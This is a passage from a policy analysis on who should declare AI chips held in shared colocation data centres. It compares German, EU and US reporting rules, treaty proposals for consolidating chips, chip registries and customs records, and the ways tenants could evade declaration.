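AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, wanted more disclosure. Its submission, *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (Bothe, 2026), argues that operators should keep publishing figures for each data centre and that the draft's new exception for trade secrets is too broad. EU law exempts only information that both EU and national law protect, whereas the draft exempts information that either protects, and German law defines trade secrets more broadly. The submission also argues for keeping section 15's duty to inform customers.

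Most of this concerns what the public can see, whereas a chip declaration would go only to a regulator. But Bothe also proposes that an operator that withholds a figure as a trade secret should have to justify this to the authority, and that rule would be useful for chip declarations too. Without it, declarants would decide for themselves which facts to leave out, and those with the most to hide would file the least complete declarations.

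The cabinet adopted the bill on 24 June 2026 (Bitkom, 2026). The text sent to parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), drops section 15. It counts a building as a data centre only if it has at least 500 kW of installed IT, so the example site with 200 kW would no longer be covered. It keeps IT operators as a separate category but removes the 50 kW minimum from their definition, so a company with one server in a large enough building would qualify.

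The Bundestag, the lower house, held its first debate overnight into 25 September, according to *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and industry still disagreed before a committee hearing in early October. On 23 October, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) still described the changes as ones the government intended to make.

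### Two American models

The United States came close to requiring declarations of AI hardware. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company, individual or organisation that would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. The reports had to state the cluster's location and total computing power. The order did not mention landlords, so a colocation operator would have had to report only if someone could show that it possessed its tenants' machines.

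The order was aimed at sites so big that their owners are seldom in doubt. Until the department set its own definition, the order covered any cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second in training AI. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit, so the threshold was equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s. At Pilz and Heim's rate, those would need between 60 and 125 MW. An enterprise tenant with 2,400 H100s has less than a twentieth of the threshold number.

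In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have turned this into quarterly reporting. The proposal kept the 10^20 threshold but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule, which it seems never to have done. No published results show how well companies would have reported.

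The American rules on reporting toxic chemicals are an older model, and they deal with landlords explicitly. Since the late 1980s, factories that use more than a set amount of certain chemicals have had to report their releases each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Many of these factories are in industrial parks, where one company owns the land and others run the plants. The EPA's rules, at 40 CFR 372.38, exempt an owner whose only interest in the facility is the real estate. If unrelated companies run separate establishments within one facility, each must treat its own establishment as a separate facility and file its own report if it exceeds the thresholds.

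A colocation building is quite like an industrial park, where the landlord provides the site and perhaps the utilities, while the tenant brings in the hazardous material and knows how much it has. But a colocation operator also sells power, cooling and security, often under long service contracts, so it could struggle to show that its only interest was the real estate. An AI law that copied the exemption would therefore have to name these services.

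Another EPA rule would be worth copying. If a facility's owner and operator are different companies, only one of them needs to report, but the EPA can hold both liable if neither does. This gives each company a reason to make sure the other has filed. A landlord with only a real-estate interest is exempt.

There are two important differences. A cage of GPUs leaves far fewer traces outside the fence than a toxic release can leave in air or water. And the EPA's rules require nothing of the landlord, so nobody has to tell the agency which plants are in the park. If a plant never files, the agency has to find it some other way.

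### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Banks must check customers' identities before opening accounts for them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing should do the same. These companies would verify their biggest customers' identities, keep records and alert the government to high-risk cases.

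In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have made this rule final either.

In a leased building, the provider under such a rule is usually the GPU cloud. The American proposal covered services whose customers run their own software but typically don't control the underlying hardware, as with a GPU cloud. A colocation tenant controls the hardware because it owns or manages the servers, so its landlord provides a different kind of service. The GPU cloud is also the company that can see how many chips a customer has rented and for how long.

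Know-your-customer rules would help with declarations by making GPU clouds known to the regulator. But they require providers to identify who uses their chips, and a provider could comply without disclosing which building the chips are in. They also miss any company that uses its own chips. If an AI developer buys 2,000 H100s and puts them in a rented cage, nobody is renting out computing, so no provider has a customer to check. Requiring the equipment's owner to declare it would cover both this developer and the GPU cloud.

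### Who is the "owner"?

So far "owner" has meant the company that both buys the machines and runs them. For a growing share of AI chips, no single company does both.

In a hypothetical case, a landlord leases an 8 MW hall to a GPU cloud. Investors set up a finance company for this one deal. It bought the hall's 6,400 H100s and leases them to the GPU cloud, whose engineers install and maintain them. An AI developer rents all 6,400 chips over the network for two years.

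| Word in the law | Company it picks out | Who else could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The finance company, if the law means the chips | The landlord, if the law means the data centre |
| Possessor | The GPU cloud | The developer, if exclusive use counts as possession |
| Operator | The landlord, if the law means the building; the GPU cloud, if it means the machines | The developer, which runs the software |
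| Compute provider | The GPU cloud | Any company that rents from the GPU cloud and rents out again |

If a law required the "owner" of the chips to declare them, the finance company would have to make the declaration, though it may have no technical staff and may never have sent anyone to the data hall. If the GPU cloud had moved 400 of the chips to another city a month earlier without permission, the finance company could sign a false declaration without knowing it was false.

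The "operator" could be any of three companies, so each could claim that the duty belonged to another. "Possessor" works better, because the GPU cloud has the chips in a hall it controls and can unplug them. But the executive order covered anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster. The finance company acquired this one and the GPU cloud possesses it, so both might have reported the same 6,400 chips, and the government could have counted 12,800 unless it matched the two reports.

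The German bill handles this chain fairly well. It defines an IT operator as whoever maintains information technology in a data centre, either as its owner or with comparable rights of use. The finance company owns the chips and the developer has rights of use, but neither maintains the machines. Only the GPU cloud meets both parts of the definition.

The bill is less clear about who operates the building. It defines the data centre's operator as whoever owns the data centre or the colocation space, or has comparable rights of use. A GPU cloud that leases a whole building for 15 years could plausibly meet that definition too. It would then no longer count as an IT operator, because the bill excludes anyone already operating the data centre from that role. In an AI agreement, this might not matter if both kinds of operator had to declare chips. If only one did, the tenant would have an incentive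 to claim the other role.

An AI agreement should therefore avoid all three words and describe the declarant by what it can do. A workable test would be which company decides where the machines go and can have them installed or removed. In this chain that company is the GPU cloud, and when a bank keeps its own servers in a rented cage, it is the bank. If a contractor does the physical work, the duty to declare stays with the company giving the instructions.

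The finance company and the developer could still serve as a check. Each could be required to tell the regulator which company runs the chips it owns or rents, and how many there are. If the finance company reports 6,400 and the GPU cloud declares 5,000, the regulator knows to ask about the other 1,400. The EPA's shared liability would strengthen this check. A finance company that could be fined when nobody declares its chips would probably make the declaration a condition of the lease, as it would with insurance.

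The party responsible for declaring can also change suddenly. If the GPU cloud goes bankrupt, the finance company may repossess the chips, or the landlord may lock the hall while it argues with the finance company over unpaid rent. The duty to declare should then pass to whoever has gained control of the chips, with a short deadline. Otherwise 6,400 chips could sit switched off in the hall for months, or be moved elsewhere, with nobody obliged to report them.

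### Splitting below the threshold

Any threshold gives a tenant a reason to stay under it. A threshold of 250 kW, the top of Dietrich's range, corresponds to about 200 H100s. A developer with 2,000 H100s could avoid reporting by setting up eleven companies, each renting its own cage for about 182 chips.

The EPA's rules on leased property cover this. Companies count as separate only if they have no common corporate or business interest, which includes common ownership and control. Under the same test, the eleven companies would have to add up their chips and declare all 2,000. But the test works only if the regulator knows the companies are connected, and a developer trying to hide the chips would conceal the connection with nominee directors and foreign holding companies.

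Splitting chips between buildings is easier, because it needs no shell companies. Dietrich doesn't specify whether the 250 kW threshold applies to each site or to a company's total. If it applied to each site, one company could put 190 chips in each of ten buildings and legally declare none of its 1,900. Böhm and colleagues report that the German authorities generally treat each building on a campus as a separate data centre, so three neighbouring buildings of 250 kW each would all fall below Germany's current threshold of 300 kW.

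The better rule applies the threshold to everything a corporate group controls in the country, then requires a breakdown by site with no minimum. The company with 190 chips in each of ten buildings would then have to declare all ten. Companies already have some reason not to split a cluster between distant buildings, because training a large model across them is harder than training it in one. That reason is much weaker for chips used to run chatbots, which work almost as well apart.

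A lower threshold would also help, and small companies could easily comply with it for chips. Energy reporting requires measurements they may not have, but a company with 40 H100s can count them in an afternoon. Germany's 50 kW threshold for management systems suggests that a duty at this level is politically possible, though the government now proposes to change the definition and industry has objected to including tenants at all.

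### Foreign tenants

A company in Singapore can rent a cage in Frankfurt, have servers delivered there and run them without opening a German office. German law can require the company to declare the chips because they are in Germany, but a fine could be hard to collect from it.

The choice of whom the law binds therefore matters. The 2024 American proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", so a foreign company holding a cluster in Virginia without an American subsidiary might have escaped it. A duty tied to the chips' location would not have this gap. It would also prevent double counting between countries if every government reported only the chips on its own territory.

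To enforce the rule on foreign tenants, a government could require them to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act already does for foreign companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The government could bar data centre operators from giving a tenant access to the space until the tenant had named one. If the representative existed only on paper, the government could still seize the machines or have them disconnected, which for a tenant with 1,000 H100s is a more serious threat than most fines.

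### Tenants who stay silent

The most serious objection to owner reporting is that the regulator may never learn of a tenant who files nothing. The file for a building can look complete even if one of its tenants has declared nothing, whereas under operator reporting the regulator at least knows which building has failed to report.

Operators would still have to supply a tenant list, which the regulator would compare with the declarations it received. Lease records could supply some of the same names if an operator failed to send its list.

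This works only if tenants with no declarable chips also have to file. Suppose a building has 40 tenants and 12 declare chips. The other 28 may include 27 firms with ordinary servers and one with 1,500 H100s, and the regulator can't tell them apart. If all 40 have to answer, and the firms with ordinary servers can tick a box marked "none", the regulator receives 39 answers and can contact the one tenant that didn't reply.

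A threshold makes this harder, because small owners could legally stay silent. Every tenant should therefore have to give the tick-box answer, or at least every tenant with enough reserved power to run a significant number of chips. A firm with three mail servers would find this a minor annoyance once a year. Keeping the list current would take real work for an operator with thousands of retail tenants, although it already needs to know who they are to bill them.

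Sub-tenants are the weak point, since the operator may not know they exist. Each tenant would have to list every company it had let into its space, and would become liable for the chips of any company it left out. Even then, matching names can only find tenants who fail to answer. To catch a tenant who falsely ticks "none", the regulator would still need some reason to inspect the cage.

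## The case for keeping declarable AI chips out of shared buildings

A tenant who falsely ticks "none" is hard to catch because its cage is one of many locked cages, most of which hold ordinary servers. A rule could allow declarable chips only in buildings, or sealed parts of buildings, that contain no other computers. An operator would then have to know about the chips before it could lawfully host them, so it could also declare them.

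The researchers who proposed this had other reasons, to do with inspections and emergency shutdowns. A better-informed declarant would be a by-product.

### The proposal and its rating

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists ways for governments to check that their rivals are keeping to an AI agreement. One is a rule against housing AI chips in the same data centre as non-AI computing. In the paper's main example of why this helps, inspectors compare the power a building draws with the power its declared chips should need. That comparison is of little use if the same supply also feeds other power-hungry machines.

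Scher and Thiergart also want governments to be able to shut AI chips down in an emergency. Cutting a building's power is a simple way to do this, but in a shared building it would also switch off other tenants' systems, such as a hospital's patient records. This is a weaker reason to keep AI chips out of colocation buildings, because the operator can often disconnect one tenant. Scher and Thiergart also list the option of unplugging only the AI servers, with cameras or inspectors to confirm it.

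They rate the feasibility of separation as "high", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and expect it to take one to two years. All their ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, an assumption they call very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of the ratings. The rating is believable for the physical work, but it doesn't cover what a government should do about existing leases, such as that of a tenant with four years left.

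### Consolidation in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include a softer version of this rule in the draft treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans, which they think could cause human extinction. Their treaty is therefore much stricter than one meant only to count chips.

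The treaty covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip servers are exactly at the limit. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to do the amount of training that the treaty bans, so the drafters consider smaller clusters fairly safe to exclude.

Each country would have 120 days to bring all its covered clusters into facilities declared to an international technical body. The country would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Updates this frequent would catch most of the short-lived clusters that the EU's yearly snapshot misses.

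The treaty requires consolidation, which means gathering AI chips into monitored facilities, but says only that countries "aim to avoid" mixing them with other hardware, apart from ancillary equipment. That exception presumably covers the ordinary processors and storage that an AI cluster needs. The drafters cite START I, the 1991 American-Soviet arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. But they concede that separation is "not strictly necessary", and that changing current practice could cause more inconvenience than monitoring mixed buildings.

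Consolidation doesn't have wide support either. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found consolidation only in this treaty. However, Scher and Thiergart suggest that moving chips into fewer data centres could simplify monitoring.

Under the treaty's definition of a cluster, chips count together if they are physically in the same place. The examples given for it include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, and the definition doesn't require a common owner. Read literally, it would treat three unrelated colocation tenants with one such server each as a covered cluster of 24 H100s, and they might not know about each other. Only the operator could add up the chips, and it would need to know what each tenant had installed.

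### How the operator's position changes

Under the EU's energy rules, operators host the machines first and ask about them later, and large tenants have refused to answer. Under a separation rule, an operator that wanted to host AI chips would have to register its building for that purpose and get a list of models and serial numbers before accepting any delivery. A hyperscaler that refused to provide the list could not avoid the requirement by renting elsewhere, because other operators would have to ask for it too. This would address operators' lack of leverage more directly than a lease clause would.

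The rule alone would not give the operator a chip count. A building reserved for AI could still have 40 tenants, each with a locked cage. The operator would know that every cage held declarable chips, but it would need the delivery lists to work out the total.

Neither Scher and Thiergart's proposal nor the draft treaty settles which company must sign the declaration. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which "AI chip owners / data center operators" must register chips, without specifying which of the two is responsible. The draft treaty requires every person or organisation with a covered cluster to report it to their own government. It also mentions workload declarations by the cluster's "operator", which could be the landlord or the GPU cloud. The choice of signatory would matter less if both companies held the same delivery list, since either could then sign a correct declaration,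 but it would still affect who could be fined.

### Leases, removals and small users

Most of the burden would fall on smaller tenants. Perhaps a quarter to a half of AI computing sits in leased space, but much of that is in buildings rented entirely by one company. Scher and colleagues would let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, in private hands, if they can be secured and monitored. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. JLL describes enterprise customers who could run between 400 and 2,400 H100s, so some would fall below the 1,000 threshold and others above it.

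Suppose a tenant has 800 H100s in a mixed building and four years left on its lease. If the chips have to leave, either the tenant pays rent for a room it can't use as planned or the landlord loses the income. The law would have to settle who bears the loss, or provide compensation for it. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government can take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner. But a rule that only restricts where chips may run might not count as taking them, so a legislature that wanted to compensate tenants should write that into the law. Scher and colleagues also suggest buying chips from their owners or offering cheap electricity to those who move.

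Moving the chips may be affordable if another building has room for them. At the 2025 price, 1,600 H100s cost about $50 million. If they have a useful life of four years, each month offline wastes about $1 million, on top of transport and new cabling. A fortnight's interruption would be tolerable, but a year's wait for a new building would waste a quarter of the chips' value. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation might require more data centre capacity. Their 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for small clusters, especially as their own timetable allows two years just to find those with 16 to 100 H100s.

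A government in less of a hurry could apply the rule only to new installations. AI chips typically last only a few years, so most existing mixed arrangements would end without anyone breaking a lease. Until then, the government would have to rely on tenants' declarations.

Small users have a more lasting problem, because a firm with 40 H100s can't fill a building. It could rent racks in a shared building reserved for AI, if there was one nearby, or sell its chips and rent computing from a cloud company. Either might suit a start-up. A bank that wants its AI servers beside its databases would lose more, and it would save a lot of money if those databases counted as "ancillary". An agreement that only needed to count chips could reduce these problems by setting its threshold well above 16.

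### Business secrets

A mixed building gives its tenants some privacy. A competitor may know that a firm rents space there without knowing whether the firm has any AI chips. But if the building appears on a list of AI sites, the competitor can roughly estimate from its power capacity the most chips it could hold, and if the building has only one tenant, all the chips there are that firm's.

Governments could keep the list secret, as the parties to START I did with the coordinates and site diagrams they exchanged. But the operator's staff and suppliers would still know where the chips were. Some governments may also object that consolidated chips are easier to attack. The drafters regard this as an advantage, because if a country broke the treaty, others could disable its chips. For military and intelligence sites, they would allow more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access.

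Housing declarable AI chips in separate buildings protects other tenants' secrets, because inspectors who visit a site reserved for AI don't have to walk past, say, a bank's servers. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities for a similar reason.

### Chips in buildings declared free of AI

Separation creates a second kind of declaration, for buildings that are supposed to contain no AI chips. The operator of an ordinary colocation building with 40 locked cages would have to declare that none of them held AI chips, while knowing no more about their contents than it does today. Separation would therefore not settle who can make a reliable declaration for these buildings, and there are many of them. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, enough to power about 80 H100s.

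Searching from outside would not help much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

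Those results are about telling data centres from other buildings. Chips inside a genuine data centre are even harder to detect, because ordinary computers also need the cooling plant and the grid connection. If a tenant put 1,500 H100s in a 20 MW colocation building, it would look the same in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI chips would be too easy to hide among other computers, which is one reason they would rather track the chips than search for secret data centres. They do suggest registering ordinary data centres that could be converted to AI, perhaps those that use more than 1 MW.

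A ban still makes cheating easier for people inside the building to recognise. In a mixed building, a technician who sees a rack of H100s has no reason for suspicion, because the tenant may have declared them. In a building on the AI-free list, the same rack is a violation whoever owns it, and the technician can report it without seeing any paperwork. Inspectors also need to find only one declarable chip, rather than count them all. The ban's advantage is relevant to colocation because outside contractors often work on tenants' servers, but it depends on someone looking into the right cage and being willing to report what they see.

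### A locked suite with its own meter

A less disruptive rule would require declarable AI chips to be kept in separate rooms instead of separate buildings. Scher and Thiergart define data centres as "buildings, or parts of buildings", and the draft treaty's list of definitions doesn't include "facility", so a sealed suite could arguably satisfy either text.

The operator of a 20 MW colocation building could set aside a 2 MW room with solid full-height walls, one door, its own network connection, and meters on every power feed, including those from the backup generators. Any tenant with declarable chips would have to keep them in that room, so the rest of the building would have none. A firm with 40 H100s could rent a rack or two there and keep its other servers elsewhere in the building. Tenants without AI chips would keep their leases and their privacy.

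The suite keeps most of what Scher and Thiergart wanted from a separate building. If its tenants declare 1,200 H100s between them, it should draw about 1.5 MW at full load. A meter reading of 1.9 MW would give the operator a reason to ask questions, whereas an extra 0.4 MW could easily go unnoticed in the whole building's reading. A normal reading proves less, because undeclared chips could be running while declared ones sit idle. Mixing older and newer chips in the same room also makes the expected power draw harder to calculate. A suite with several tenants needs a meter for each, because a single meter wouldn't show the operator which tenant to ask.

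The suite's single door is at least as useful as its meter. Cameras or guards could check everything entering or leaving against the delivery lists. Scher and Thiergart propose this for whole data centres, and it has a precedent in START I. In an emergency, the operator could cut power to the suite and leave the rest of the building running.

A suite in a shared building would not have a clean boundary. Inspectors would have to check above the ceiling and under the floor for cables carrying power or data to the room next door. All tenants would still share the loading dock, so a crate of GPUs could go to the suite or to an ordinary cage. The cages outside the suite would also be convenient places to hide undeclared chips. A tenant with 1,000 declared chips in the suite could put another 200 in its old cage and connect the two by optical fibre, and neither the suite's meter nor checks at its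 door would detect the extra chips.

Inspectors who come to count the chips in the suite could also look into some of the other cages on the same visit, which they couldn't do if those cages were in another building. They would need a legal right to enter them, and the operator would have to write that right into every tenant's lease, including those of tenants with only a few mail servers. For retail colocation, this is probably better than removing all AI chips from the building. For a wholesale tenant that already fills a building with AI chips, the suite adds nothing.

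## The case for tracing chips through sales, export and import records

A tenant that declares 1,000 chips in an AI suite and hides another 200 in its old cage must have obtained all 1,200 from someone. A government with the sellers' records could ask the tenant about the undeclared 200 without searching the building. The same records would also show if a tenant had taken delivery of 1,500 H100s but declared none.

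The main advantage of tracing chips through sales, export and import records is that it works even if neither the data centre operator nor the tenant is honest. It is realistic because so few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging used in the leading AI chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator could therefore learn about nearly every new AI chip from a handful of companies, all of them too large to disappear quickly.

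### Following a chip from the factory to the rack

A full chain of custody would start when the factory tests a chip and enters its serial number in a registry. Each time the chip changed hands, the old holder would report the transfer and the new holder would confirm it. Suppose a GPU cloud wants 800 H100s. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which builds them into 100 servers and sells those to a distributor. The distributor sells the servers to the GPU cloud, which has them delivered to a hall it leases. The registry would show a new holder after each sale and, after delivery, the address of the hall.

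A false entry would usually need two companies to agree on it. If a distributor reports selling 800 chips to a GPU cloud and the cloud company confirms buying only 600, the regulator knows that one of them is wrong. A tenant's declaration comes only from the tenant, so the regulator has no second company's report to compare it with.

Tracing AI chips through sales, export and import records has much wider support than moving them into separate buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six track chip production.

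Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that tracking works however low an agreement sets its threshold. A registry lists each chip, so it works as well for 40 chips as for 40,000, whereas satellites miss small sites. The two expect theft in transit to become a bigger problem if a few chips are enough to break the agreement. Secret chip factories could also become feasible as the chips needed for a violation get easier to make, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre. If tracking failed altogether, governments could stop production, since there are so few factories to close.

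Koopmanschap and Barten's argument depends on every chip going to a monitored facility where inspectors have physical access to it, and on governments refusing by default any transfer out of the system. A retail cage has none of these protections. The registry would show that 800 chips had entered the building, but if 100 of them later left, only the tenant might know. Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal and commercial obstacles, which account for most of the difficulty with colocation.

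The operator could help with this last step without looking inside the cage. Its staff often receive tenants' deliveries at the loading dock, so they could scan the serial numbers on each crate and send the regulator a receipt. They could do the same for crates going out. The operator can do this well, but it can't do the same for estimating the capacity of servers it has never seen. However, a label doesn't prove what is inside a crate, and a tenant with a key to its own cage can carry chips out in a rucksack.

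Chips break, so a registry has to let tenants remove dead ones. A tenant that wanted 50 unregistered chips could report 50 working ones as scrapped. The regulator would need some proof, such as confirmation from the maker that it had received the broken chips.

How much such leaks matter depends on the agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want states to be able to confirm that nobody has hidden AI data centres or large scattered collections of chips, but they are concerned with computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. A registry could lose track of 50 chips in one cage and still be good enough for that purpose, as long as the same thing wasn't happening in a hundred other cages. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need much better records, because it covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

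### Owners without addresses

No registry like this exists for the world's AI chips, but researchers have tried to reconstruct part of one from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and the remaining 3.4 million to various smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

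It is impressive that Epoch could attribute 78% of chips to an owner without access to any company's books. However, it estimates each company's total from evidence such as financial reports and can't trace individual chips, so its figures couldn't show who had sold the 1,500 H100s in a particular cage.

According to the same account, Epoch had identified the facilities for far fewer chips, about 3 million, or 15% of the total. If Epoch also knew who owned all of those, nearly 13 million other chips had a known owner but no known address.

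The 15% figure is out of date. The 99 large sites now on Epoch's list have enough IT power for about 12.5 million H100s, at Pilz and Heim's rate. We can't calculate the new share from this, because the world's stock of chips has also grown and newer chips use more power. It is probably well above 15%.

More work of this kind won't necessarily find the buildings that matter here, because Epoch looks for large sites and the hard cases in colocation are small tenants. Even for the biggest companies, an inspector who knew exactly how many chips a company owned would still not know which landlords to visit. Microsoft, for example, gets about 40% of its data centre capacity from colocation, by DC Byte's count.

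A regulator can still use a company's total purchases to check its declarations. Suppose a GPU cloud declares 1,200 chips in one leased building and 1,800 in another, but bought 3,500 according to sellers' records. The regulator can ask where the other 500 are. Most may be in a warehouse waiting for a building to open, which is common, and the company should be able to show them to an inspector.

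Chips might also help to report their own location. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed having a chip exchange signals with servers at known locations and timing the replies. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. That could show that a chip sold to a company in Frankfurt was not in Shanghai, but not which of Frankfurt's many data centres it was in, or which cage.

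### What a customs entry records

Governments already keep customs records, which look a little like a chip registry because most AI chips cross a border before anyone uses them. Here is what American customs would learn if the GPU cloud imported its 100 servers, each with eight H100s, at the 2025 price of roughly $250,000 a server.

| Field | Entry in this example | What it tells someone looking for chips |
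|---|---|---|
| Tariff code | 8471.50, for computer processing units | The crates contain computers of some kind |
| Quantity | 100 | The number of servers, which is an eighth of the number of chips |
| Value | $25 million | At $250,000 each, these are probably AI servers |
| Importer of record | A customs broker | Who answers for the duty and the accuracy of the entry |
| Consignee | The GPU cloud's head office | Probably who bought the servers |
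| Delivery address | Virginia | The main form asks only for the state |

Tariff codes are of limited use for identifying AI servers. The first six digits are the same in most countries, and at that level AI servers fall under the same headings as ordinary servers. Chips that arrive on separate boards instead of inside finished servers may come in under 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general. The value is often a better clue. An ordinary server might cost $10,000, so one that costs $250,000 stands out. But a large storage system can also be expensive, and an importer that wanted to hide AI servers could bring in the boards and the empty servers separately.

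An American tariff changed this slightly in January 2026, when the Trump administration put a 25% duty on certain advanced AI chips and the equipment containing them. It defined them by computing performance and memory speed, because no tariff code identified them. Importers of goods under the relevant codes must add a second code, which shows whether the goods meet the technical definition and, if so, whether they qualify for an exemption. One exemption is for equipment going into American data centres.

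For a few months, customs had something close to a category for AI chips, but its definition was very narrow when the tariff began. It covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not the H100, whose memory is too slow, or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are too powerful. An entry marked as outside the definition could therefore be a rack of office servers or some of the best AI hardware in the world. The code for the data centre exemption shows that goods are meant for a data centre, but not which one.

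The tariff was narrow because it was mainly a way to take a share of sales to China. In January 2026, the US government began considering exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. Every shipment must also be tested in a US laboratory before export, and the duty applies when the chips arrive in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that the Chinese recipients must screen their own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely. The laboratory should produce a reliable count of these chips, but after export the American government has to rely on the buyer.

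The importer of record is the party legally responsible for a customs entry. Under American law, this can be the owner, the buyer or a customs broker they appoint. Specialist firms also act as importer of record for technology companies sending equipment to countries where they have no office. A typical customer is a Singaporean company with a cage in a Frankfurt data centre. The importer named in customs records may therefore be a firm that never owned the servers and has no involvement with them after they clear customs.

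If colocation operators acted as importers for their tenants, they would have to know what was arriving, but large operators generally refuse to do this. An importer is liable for unpaid duty and for mistakes in the customs entry, and an operator has little reason to accept that risk for equipment it doesn't own. The 2026 tariff gave operators more reason to refuse, because an importer that wrongly claimed an exemption on $25 million of H200s would owe $6.25 million.

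Outsiders can learn little from US customs data, because the government keeps individual entries confidential. It publishes totals for each tariff code and country, and private companies sell data from ships' cargo manifests, but these manifests miss AI servers that arrive by air or by lorry from Mexico, as they often do. A US regulator could see the individual entries if the law allowed it. Foreign inspectors checking a treaty would see only what the US government chose to hand over.

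A government could fix several of these faults by adding two fields to customs declarations for computers above a certain price, one for the chips' serial numbers and one for the address of the building where they will run. The buyer usually knows both by the time the servers ship. Customs officers already have the power to open a few crates and check the serial numbers. The address would be harder to check, since the importer could honestly name one building and the owner could choose another a week later.

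### Where the trail breaks

Resellers are the first weak point. A distributor may buy 5,000 chips, import them in its own name and sell them to 30 companies over the following year. The customs entry names only the distributor. Its sales ledger would list the 30 buyers, but a regulator would need a legal right to see it, and some of them may sell their chips on again. The registry would have to record every resale to keep track of who owns the chips.

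Moves after import create even fewer records. A company that drives 400 chips from Virginia to Texas crosses no national border, so it files no customs declaration. In the EU, goods that have cleared customs in Rotterdam can travel to Frankfurt or Warsaw without another import declaration, which makes national customs records a poor guide to which member state a chip is in. This is a serious weakness for colocation, because tenants can easily change buildings.

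When any new registry started, millions of chips would also already be installed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of these to be registered through a declaration when the agreement begins, which again raises the question of who should sign for a shared building. They note that if new chips were tracked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden chips only at the start. The number of hidden chips would then fall as the old ones wore out. In the meantime, a tenant caught with unregistered chips could say that they were old ones somebody had overlooked.

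Some chips never go through an ordinary sale. Google and Amazon design AI chips and install them in data centres they run, so there may be no invoice from a chip seller to show where the chips went. TSMC makes these chips and could report how many it had delivered, but after that only the designer's own records would track them. Huawei's AI chips are a bigger problem for an international agreement. Factories in China now make them, and chips that stay in the country never pass through customs. Tracing them would need Chinese manufacturers to report to the same registry as TSMC.

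The last weakness is that people lie about their hardware. In one American case, prosecutors accuse the defendants of sending AI servers to China and setting up dummy servers in their place for auditors to find. An auditor who only counts servers could miss such a swap, so verifying a registry also requires checking that the servers are the right ones.

Serial numbers on stickers don't prove that a server is genuine, because a smuggler can move a sticker to a dummy. A better test would use the secret key that Nvidia builds into its recent data centre chips. An auditor could send the chip a random number and have it return a digital signature that only a chip with that key could produce, so a dummy server would fail. Baker and colleagues list on-chip security as one of six possible layers of verification, but warn that people will probably be able to get round such features until researchers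 have made substantial progress. More simply, the auditor could choose a server at random and watch a technician run a demanding AI program on it.

Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, which they consider relatively ready to use. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Colocation may help, since many of the people who would move a tenant's servers do not work for the tenant.

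### The American rule of November 2026

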